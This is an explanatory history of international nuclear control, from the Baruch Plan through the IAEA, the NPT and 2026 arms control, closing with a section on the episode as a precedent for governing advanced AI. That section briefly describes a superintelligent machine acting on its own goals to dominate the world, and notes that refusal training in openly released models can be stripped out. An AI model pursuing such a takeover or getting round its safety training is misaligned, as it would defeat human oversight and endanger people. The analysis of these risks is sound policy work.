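During most of its atomic monopoly, the United States did not have enough bombs. At the end of 1948 it had about fifty, roughly half the number that planners had wanted in January 1946 for a first attack on Soviet cities. The stockpile was much larger by 1949, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August. The best opportunity for force therefore lasted about a year and coincided with the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, to which Truman responded with an airlift.

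American intelligence also did not know where most Soviet atomic sites were. The sites were far apart, so an air raid might have destroyed a few plants and missed the rest. Poor intelligence also made war seem less urgent. Many officials trusted Groves's forecasts that a Soviet bomb was many years away, and some even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. This overconfidence had made the United States less willing to compromise in negotiations, but it also helped to keep it from attacking. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reliable news of Soviet progress might have produced a crisis and a stronger demand for a strike.

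Western Europe would probably have suffered if the United States had attacked the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had cut its army from about 500 divisions to 175, but these were still far stronger than the Western forces facing them. Zaidi and Dafoe put those forces at 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in the west of the continent. They estimate that the Red Army would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They expect millions of Soviet deaths, hundreds of thousands or even millions among America's allies, and tens of thousands of American combat deaths. They call these estimates crude, but America's allies were unlikely to welcome a war that risked occupation and so many deaths.

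Americans did not want another war. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support for a preventive war began to grow noticeably only after 1950, when the American nuclear monopoly was over. Containment also gave officials an alternative to war. Most military leaders believed that Moscow wanted to avoid a war and that alliances and economic aid could stop Soviet expansion.

Many officials also thought that a surprise attack would be wrong. NSC-68, a secret statement of American strategy from April 1950 that Blitz quotes, called preventive war "generally unacceptable to Americans" and warned that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". It added that a victory would make it harder to create a satisfactory international order. NSC-68 was written after the Soviet test, when an attack had become more dangerous, so it cannot show how much moral objections mattered in 1947. But it presented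 them as a serious reason separate from the military ones.

A successful raid would only have delayed the Soviet bomb program. Soviet physicists would still have known how to make a bomb, the uranium would still have been in the ground, and Stalin would have had a stronger reason to hide the next set of plants. To prevent rebuilding, the United States would have had to bomb again every few years or occupy the country.

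If Stalin had instead yielded to an ultimatum, the inspectors would have represented governments that had just threatened to bomb the sites being inspected. Their reports would have been even more dangerous to the Soviet Union than those of Baruch's Authority, and each time a Soviet official turned them away, Washington would have had to decide again whether to go to war.

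## The limits on sovereignty that states later accepted

By the end of 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, and neither expected to give them up. Over the next fifteen years they settled for a much narrower arrangement than the Baruch Plan, in which most other countries would promise never to build a bomb and would let foreign inspectors check their nuclear industries, while the states that already had bombs would keep them.

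### From Atoms for Peace to an inspectorate

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower, who as a general had doubted Baruch's penalties, proposed to the UN General Assembly that the main nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electric power. The speech became known as Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower thought governments could start with small contributions and avoid "the irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account of the talks up to early 1956, he did not explicitly mention safeguards.

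Moscow replied much as Gromyko had in 1946, by asking first for a ban on using atomic weapons. In April 1954 Molotov added a better argument, that power stations would make bomb material as a by-product, so spreading them would increase the world's supply. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had used the same fact to argue for international ownership. The Americans answered that they could find ways to keep the material from being diverted to weapons, and in September the Soviet government agreed to look at them.

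Washington was meanwhile drafting a charter with friendly governments, including the main uranium producers outside the Soviet bloc, and told Moscow it would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. In November 1954 the Soviet Union stopped making the ban a condition for talks. The following July it offered the agency 50 kg of fissile material, enough for a few bombs at most, but still wanted suppliers to deal directly with customers. On 1 October 1955 it accepted an agency that would hold material and send inspectors to check how countries used the material, "with due observation of sovereign rights".

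The State Department account suggests that a meeting of experts in Geneva that August may have helped change the Soviet position, but the terms probably mattered more. Inspectors would follow the agency's material into the countries that received it. The Soviet Union had its own uranium and plants and needed no help, so no inspector would have to see a Soviet mine, and the agency could not give American bombers a map of targets, as Baruch's survey might have done. Soviet officials also wanted political influence, contact with foreign scientists, and a say in an industry the United States might otherwise dominate.

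Countries that expected to receive aid, and therefore to be inspected, were less content. *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* describes how they and the uranium producers often formed rival blocs, and how developing countries warned against "atomic colonialism". India opposed strict safeguards, with Soviet support. Governments still agreed on a statute in October 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957, with headquarters in Vienna.

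The international bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower proposed never became important, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency acquired a large fuel reserve only in 2019, when it received 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their usual supplier. The agency is best known for its inspections, which Eisenhower had hoped to postpone.

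### The agency and the Authority compared

| | The Authority in Baruch's plan | The IAEA today |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | All uranium and thorium once mined, and the dangerous plants | A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan; governments and companies own the rest |
| Right of entry | Staff run the dangerous plants and inspect all other atomic work | Inspectors visit declared sites on agreed terms, and more places where a state has signed an additional protocol |
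| Scope | Every member state | All nuclear material in most states; selected plants in India, Israel and Pakistan; whatever the five recognised nuclear powers volunteer |
| Penalties | Fixed in advance for five grave violations | Loss of aid and membership rights, and a report to the UN Security Council |
| Veto | None for a violator | None on the agency's own board; the usual veto in the Council |
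| States with bombs | Give them up once control works | Keep them |

This system is closer to Gromyko's inspection plan of June 1947 than to Baruch's plan, because Gromyko's also left the plants in national hands. Western governments thought Gromyko's plan too weak for the Soviet Union, but later accepted something similar for countries they feared less. The main difference is that Gromyko's inspectors would have visited American and Soviet plants.

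Western delegates had also complained that inspectors who mostly saw declared sites might never find undeclared ones. Their concern proved justified in Iraq, where inspectors in the 1980s regularly visited the research centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enrichment, some of them at the same centre. The agency responded in 1997 with the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

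Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements that year, and 137 of them also had an additional protocol in force. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. In 61 others, it could confirm this only for the material that governments had declared.

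### How safeguards work

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must notice the loss. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites the agency's 2022 glossary, which sets the amount at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled bomb-maker could build a bomb with less than a significant quantity.

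The second answer is the detection time, the longest that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. The agency bases this on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state already has the workshops and has built and tested the other components. The goal is about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used reactor fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

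Ordinary power reactors are fairly easy to watch because their fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count, seal and film. A used assembly holds roughly 5 kg of plutonium, so a government would have to remove two to obtain a significant quantity. It would then need a plant to extract the plutonium from the intensely radioactive fuel.

A plant that extracts plutonium is much harder to check, because the material flows through it as a liquid or powder. Suppose that one handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Inspectors calculate

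material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The balance would be zero if nobody had taken anything and every measurement were perfect. A standard error of 1 per cent of the year's throughput, however, would be 80 kg. A theft would then have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 263 kg (33 significant quantities), to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. An annual balance would also come far too late to meet the one-month goal.

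If the operator draws up a balance every month with the same relative error, the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. A thief who took 8 kg in equal amounts over the year would remove only two-thirds of a kilogram a month, which is a tenth of the monthly standard error.

Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and samples, and they are permanently present at large plants. These measures make theft much harder, but the calculation supports the consultants' decision to class such plants as dangerous and leave most reactors under national control.

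### Euratom's legal ownership

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg accepted what looks like the central idea of 1946 when they signed a treaty in March 1957 creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The treaty makes the Community the legal owner of all the plutonium and enriched uranium under its safeguards, whoever produced or imported it. All twenty-seven members of the European Union now belong to Euratom.

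This ownership has little practical effect from day to day. The same treaty gives anyone who lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to Euratom's rules. Governments decide whether to build reactors, and companies run their own and bear the profit or loss on their fuel. Unlike the proposed Authority, the Community does not distribute plants among its members to balance their power. It also does not own material outside its safeguards, such as material in weapons. France remained in Euratom when it tested its first bomb in 1960.

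Other parts of the treaty have more practical effect. A supply agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel, although companies usually negotiate the terms. Inspectors answer to the European Commission, which can punish a company directly by withdrawing its nuclear material or placing the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission placed a fuel factory at Lingen in West Germany under outside administration.

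Lippmann and the federalists wanted this kind of enforcement, which targets whoever breaks the rules rather than a whole nation. It works because the member states' own courts and officials uphold it. Euratom has never had to enforce its rules against a government determined to build a bomb in defiance of its neighbours.

### The bargain of 1968

The IAEA's statute did not stop a country from making bombs with its own material. By 1964 Britain, France and China had joined the United States and the Soviet Union in testing them. The two superpowers now both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the treaty has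 191 parties.

The treaty counts a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and only those five countries had done so. Every other party promises never to acquire a bomb and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful atomic energy and is promised help with it. The five powers promise not to help anyone else get the bomb, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

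Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only states without nuclear weapons accepted obligations that inspectors could verify. The treaty's disarmament clause has no date, stages or inspectors, so it is even vaguer about when the arsenals would end than Acheson's "at some stage". The Soviet Union, which in 1946 had refused to open its territory first and wait for the United States to disarm, now joined the United States in asking states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection first and wait for disarmament.

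Most governments had reasons to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many were not planning to build a bomb and wanted assurance that their neighbours would not, while others relied on American or Soviet protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so they could no longer make a further extension conditional on disarmament.

The NPT also did not solve the problem that had led the consultants to reject inspection of national plants. A member may lawfully enrich uranium or separate plutonium if it reports the material. It may then withdraw by declaring that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice, whereas the consultants had hoped for a year's warning of a seizure.

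### Arsenals and violations in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five recognised powers, India, Pakistan, North Korea, and Israel, which has never confirmed it. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. The total has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620.

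The agency's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements.

| State | Date of finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government had reported its predecessor's small-scale work |
| North Korea | 1993 | It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
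| Libya | 2004 | It had agreed to give up its programme |
| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Unresolved |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel had already bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 |

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and other members still disagree about its status. The list covers only violations that inspectors or foreign governments found, so it does not show how many went undetected.

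Iran is the most serious open case. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports the agency's estimate that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before June 2025. That contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By the formula for separative work, about 98 per cent of the work of reaching bomb grade is already done. A hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year could turn this material into 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium in about eight days, compared with fifty weeks if it started from natural uranium, though making a weapon would take longer.

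On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. A second war began in February 2026, and in September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

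The IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material, which is different from having evidence of diversion. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency has also never inspected another enrichment plant at Isfahan and does not know exactly where it is. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens its nuclear sites. Iran may be hiding a weapons effort, but a government that expects more bombing also has good reason not to show foreigners what survived. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s was ambiguous in the same way.

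The NPT's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names a disputed paragraph on Iran as the main cause. The treaty remains in force, and *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments still voice strong support for it but have done little to follow through.

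Arms control between the United States and Russia is in a worse state. The 2010 New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the United States did not accept because it wanted China included, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of an informal six-month understanding to avoid drastic steps, but Kommersant says no unofficial understanding existed.

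On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### Success or postponement

In 1963 President John Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine have it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Twenty nuclear states would form 190 possible pairs of opponents, compared with 36 for nine. Most of those pairs would never quarrel, but crises might have been much harder to manage.

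Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. American protection also helped by giving West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Safeguards contributed by easing the fear, which the consultants had identified, that a neighbour might be arming in secret. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals that both had enrichment programmes, set up a joint agency to inspect each other.

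Partial control did much less to restrain the great-power arms race that Bohr, Stimson and Baruch had feared. The American stockpile had begun to shrink before the NPT took effect, but the Soviet one grew so fast that the combined total kept rising until the mid-1980s. Later treaties reduced both arsenals, but never enough for either society to survive a nuclear war, and the last of those treaties has now lapsed. Peace between the nuclear powers has depended on deterrence and luck as well as on agreements.

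The Baruch Plan might have prevented that arms race had it worked, but Moscow would very probably have rejected any version that Congress would approve. The realistic alternative to partial control was therefore no control, and by that standard inspection and the NPT have done well. They have also delayed the spread of the bomb, in some cases by decades, and several governments changed their minds about it in that time. Iran shows how quickly that gain can disappear. While inspectors had access, they could measure its enriched uranium to within a few kilograms, but since the bombing nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where it is.

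## The episode as a precedent for controlling advanced AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI treat the Baruch Plan as a model for an international body with a monopoly on the most dangerous AI work. Others study its failure for warnings about how governments handle offers of international control. Writers on strategy also cite the four years when only the United States had the bomb as evidence of what a country does with a decisive lead.

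Most people who cite the episode as a precedent for controlling advanced AI are thinking about superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. They fear that its makers could not control it, or that one government would use it to dominate the rest.

### An international monopoly

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, identify four arrangements that might govern states' military use of AI:

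- states agree not to spread the technology and adopt norms for using it, much as they did with the NPT;
- states or an international body closely supervise AI development in every country;
- a single international organisation controls the most advanced AI;
- one country becomes dominant because others cannot close its lead.

They trace the idea of an international monopoly to the early nuclear era and think governments should consider it again. Its main attraction is that it would need less intrusive monitoring than separate national programmes would. If only one organisation may build the largest AI systems, anyone else's attempt is a violation, whatever its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted the Authority to own the mines for the same reason.

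Emery‑Xu and colleagues accept that a monopoly might erode national sovereignty, and conclude that it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible. They also know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They present this as an objection to close supervision, but it is at least as strong an objection to a monopoly, which would require those powers to hand the technology over.

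Others have made more definite proposals. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single body to develop advanced AI, whose members would enforce a worldwide ban on development by anyone else. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign founded in 2024, wants a treaty to create a strong global authority. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was more cautious. It described four possible bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set and monitor standards, one to develop AI and share access to it, and one to carry out safety research. The body that developed AI would most resemble the Authority, but it would be a partnership between governments and companies.

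A monopoly on AI would be harder to protect from the countries hosting it than the Authority's monopoly would have been. The consultants had counted on at least a year's warning after a seizure, but a finished AI system is a set of computer files. A government that seized the data centre holding them could copy the files and start using the system almost immediately, leaving its neighbours little time to respond.

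The monopoly would also raise again the problem of tyranny that the federalists faced. Baruch's Authority would have owned bomb material but had no army. An organisation with the only superintelligence might be stronger than all its members, and they would have to rely on its constitution to restrain it.

### Lessons from the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of the Baruch Plan for people thinking about how to govern technologies such as AI, and they draw nine lessons from it. Radical proposals can become official policy. People support or oppose control for different reasons, and support from realists, who think mainly about national power, may be crucial. Secrecy and public opinion will affect the debate. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them naive. Governments mostly muddle through. A workable agreement is hard to reach, and trying to reach one is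 risky.

Most of these lessons would apply to any difficult negotiation. It is more surprising that ideas as radical as Baruch's won support. Zaidi and Dafoe think such ideas need both a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. AI may prove disruptive enough, but people have not just lived through a world war that made them doubt ordinary politics, and governments are not setting up a new United Nations.

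They also found that merely opening talks carried risks. Negotiations raised public hopes for a good agreement, so Truman's officials had a political reason to make sure Moscow took the blame if the talks failed. During the fight over the Atomic Energy Act, Republicans and conservatives who sided with the military tended to side with it on international control too, and international control became a more partisan issue. The same could happen with AI if legislators fight over regulating companies while diplomats are discussing a treaty.

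*International Control of Powerful Technology* warns that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. It therefore puts more weight on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions than on the failure of the talks. That emphasis is sensible. Groves's forecasts, for example, show how a government can rely on a confident expert whose evidence almost nobody can check. The failure itself is much weaker evidence about whether the United States and China could agree on AI.

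### What a country does with a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the American atomic monopoly to consider whether a project far ahead of its rivals in AI would use its lead to create a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making body at the top. He thought the United States could have tried to create one after 1945, either by building many more bombs and threatening to destroy any rival nuclear programme, or by using its arsenal to bargain for a strong world government without a veto. People proposed both courses at the time, and neither produced a singleton.

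Bostrom suggested that a human organisation might hold back because its leaders may dislike large gambles, obey moral rules, doubt that their advantage is decisive, or fail to agree among themselves. He thought these restraints might be much weaker in a superintelligent machine acting on its own goals. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that nobody has reason to expect the developer of a transformative AI to be as restrained as the United States was.

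The 1940s are weak evidence about whether moral objections would stop a country from starting a preventive war it could win easily. The American lead never offered an easy victory, so officials with such objections did not have to choose between their principles and a quick success.

A lead in AI might also be worth more than a lead in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious level at which better AI stops being useful. The lead a developer needs depends on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in three months, a developer six months ahead could finish before its rival had started. If the change took ten years, a six-month lead would matter much less, and several countries would probably advance together.

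### Computing chips and uranium

Developers train a modern AI system by using a computer to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. This takes algorithms, data and computing power. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that algorithms and data are fairly easy to copy or steal, but computing power comes from specialised chips, whose supply chain governments could control at several points. Most proposals for a treaty therefore treat chips as the input to control, as the consultants treated uranium.

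Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, which geologists kept finding more of. Advanced chips have to be manufactured. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, leads in making AI chips, and any rival would need equipment that few firms can supply.

The United States already uses this advantage against China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The policy resembles Groves's attempt to buy up the world's uranium. It may slow a rival, but it also gives that rival a strong reason to build its own supply. Groves's share of existing mines was a poor guide to how much uranium Stalin could extract, and a country's share of today's chip output may be an equally poor guide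 to what China could make in ten years.

The bigger difference is that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while the computing power needed for a given AI system has been falling fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to a third of its previous level every year.

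They would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the limit. But if training methods became three times more efficient each year for three years, 16 chips could match the result of that two-year run in about 27 days, using 27 times fewer operations. Controlling chips would then do little unless governments also stopped research into more efficient training.

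The consultants also worried that enrichment plants might become smaller, but they never proposed stopping the rest of physics. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would have to restrict a large part of computer science, including research into better AI methods and more efficient AI chips. They say they dislike this but see no alternative.

### Safe and dangerous AI work

The consultants classed work as dangerous if it solved one of three physical problems in making a bomb. Nobody has an equally clear test for AI. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors could not safely wait to see whether a system met that definition. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations instead.

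The draft treaty sets its training limit at 10²⁴ operations, in the belief that systems trained below it would be safe with the methods of 2025. The limit is low, and between 50 and 100 systems had exceeded it by the middle of that year. Anyone can download some of these, so the treaty would not recall them. It would instead ban further training above 10²³ operations, which might make them more capable.

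This leaves a problem much like the one with denaturing. A developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the files can often remove this training with little extra work. Safeguards built into a freely available AI system therefore provide far less delay than the consultants expected from a denaturant.

### Detecting forbidden work

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. This is a much better starting point than American planners had in 1946. A treaty that required both governments to declare their largest data centres would reveal less new information to each side.

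Inspectors who find the chips must still establish how they are being used, because the same data centre can run a permitted system for its customers or train a forbidden one. They would at first need regular physical access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that secure devices for checking their use remotely would take two to five years to develop. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers, but they also warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of them.

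Nuclear accounting also has no equivalent for software. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, an inventory can show the loss, but it can't show that someone has copied an AI system, because the original is still there.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that a country does not lose explosives when inspectors count them, but a cyber weapon derives almost all its value from secrecy. A government that shows one to inspectors may be telling its rival which flaw to repair. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore worse for some military uses of AI than it was for bombs. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring applies mostly to regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive.

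### Private companies and a danger nobody has seen

In 1946 the American government owned the plants, the bombs and the fissile material, and could have transferred them by treaty. Today private companies do most AI development, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect this to continue regardless of what governments do. A government could still license or seize data centres, but it would first have to overcome opposition from firms with money and allies in the legislature. Mining executives helped persuade Baruch to leave mines in national hands, and they had much less at stake than a company whose whole business is AI.

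AI is also already part of the economy, whereas no atomic power stations existed in 1946. Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as a deep but narrow technology, which changed war and little else, and expect advanced AI to be deep and broad. Strict control of AI would therefore cost more and affect more people.

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison for this reason. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. Their case is strongest for harms that can be detected and repaired, such as most fraud and many cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against, and that defences may come too late even where they would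 eventually work.

The two sides disagree partly because the danger from advanced AI is still a prediction. When Baruch spoke, people already knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is disturbing, but most respondents put the chance lower. Governments seem unlikely to accept foreign inspectors on such divided advice, when they refused them in 1946 despite being certain that the bomb worked.

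Advanced AI would be easier to control than the bomb in one respect. The United States had bombs in 1946 and the Soviet Union had none, so any sequence of steps towards disarmament seemed unfair to one of them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Two countries that close could accept the same limits on the same day. They would also be giving up something neither yet had, so inspectors would not have to search for hidden superintelligences.

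### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed treaty text of this kind, in fifteen articles with commentary. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers learned how to build it safely.

| | Baruch Plan | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns uranium once mined and manages dangerous plants | Companies and governments keep their chips, in declared data centres |
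| Forbidden to states and companies | Atomic weapons and unlicensed dangerous work | Training above the limit, and research that would advance AI or help people evade control |
| Inspection | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Inspectors watch declared sites, and can visit suspected ones at short notice |
| Penalties | Fixed in advance for five grave violations | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack |
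| Veto | None for a violator | The United States and China each have one |
| Stages | American bombs go last, with no date | Both countries disclose information first, then test methods of verification, then accept limits |

The proposed treaty would leave chips in private ownership because monitoring makes a transfer of ownership unnecessary. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Owners of small groups might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

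Governments would still give up a good deal of sovereignty. A company planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either side could refuse permission, so a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a system in Texas.

Other countries would have less say. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which could amend the treaty for everyone. A country that disliked an amendment could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. The NPT requires three months' notice and lets the departing state keep its nuclear plants.

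The veto creates a familiar difficulty because either council member could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence agencies when inspections are blocked. They also let any member act against a violator without a vote, which was Wallace's answer to Baruch in 1946. If Washington had credible evidence of a secret Chinese project, it could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

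The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The draft bases this promise on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it stretches to cover preparations for superintelligence, much as Baruch's delegation had considered doing for preparations for a bomb. The promise is meant to prevent a limited strike from becoming a wider war, but Acheson's objection still holds. A promise made in peacetime would do little to calm a nuclear-armed government whose territory was under attack.

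Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there might be very little time to respond to an open breach. If it ran as efficiently as the 16 chips in their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about 117 days, or less than a month if the government used five such centres. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues judged that loss too great.

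The paper's stages are fairer than Baruch's because the United States and China would reveal the locations of their data centres at about the same time. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and limited disclosures, then set up communication channels and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after those steps. The paper presents this as one possible path and acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

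### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

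In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced AI systems before release.

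Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside an account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording is broader and does not mention military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

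These steps roughly match the early stages that Scher and colleagues imagined, and they limit sovereignty very little. The dialogue and the incident channel leave each government free to build whatever it likes. The understanding about military decisions would restrict how armed forces use AI if both governments kept to it, but neither has offered a way to check. Outside observers may be unable to tell whether a weapon waits for an officer's approval.

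Truman had publicly committed the United States to seeking international control within three months of Hiroshima. Trump has taken the opposite position on AI. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also called for care. A few days later, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would bind American companies but not limit China.
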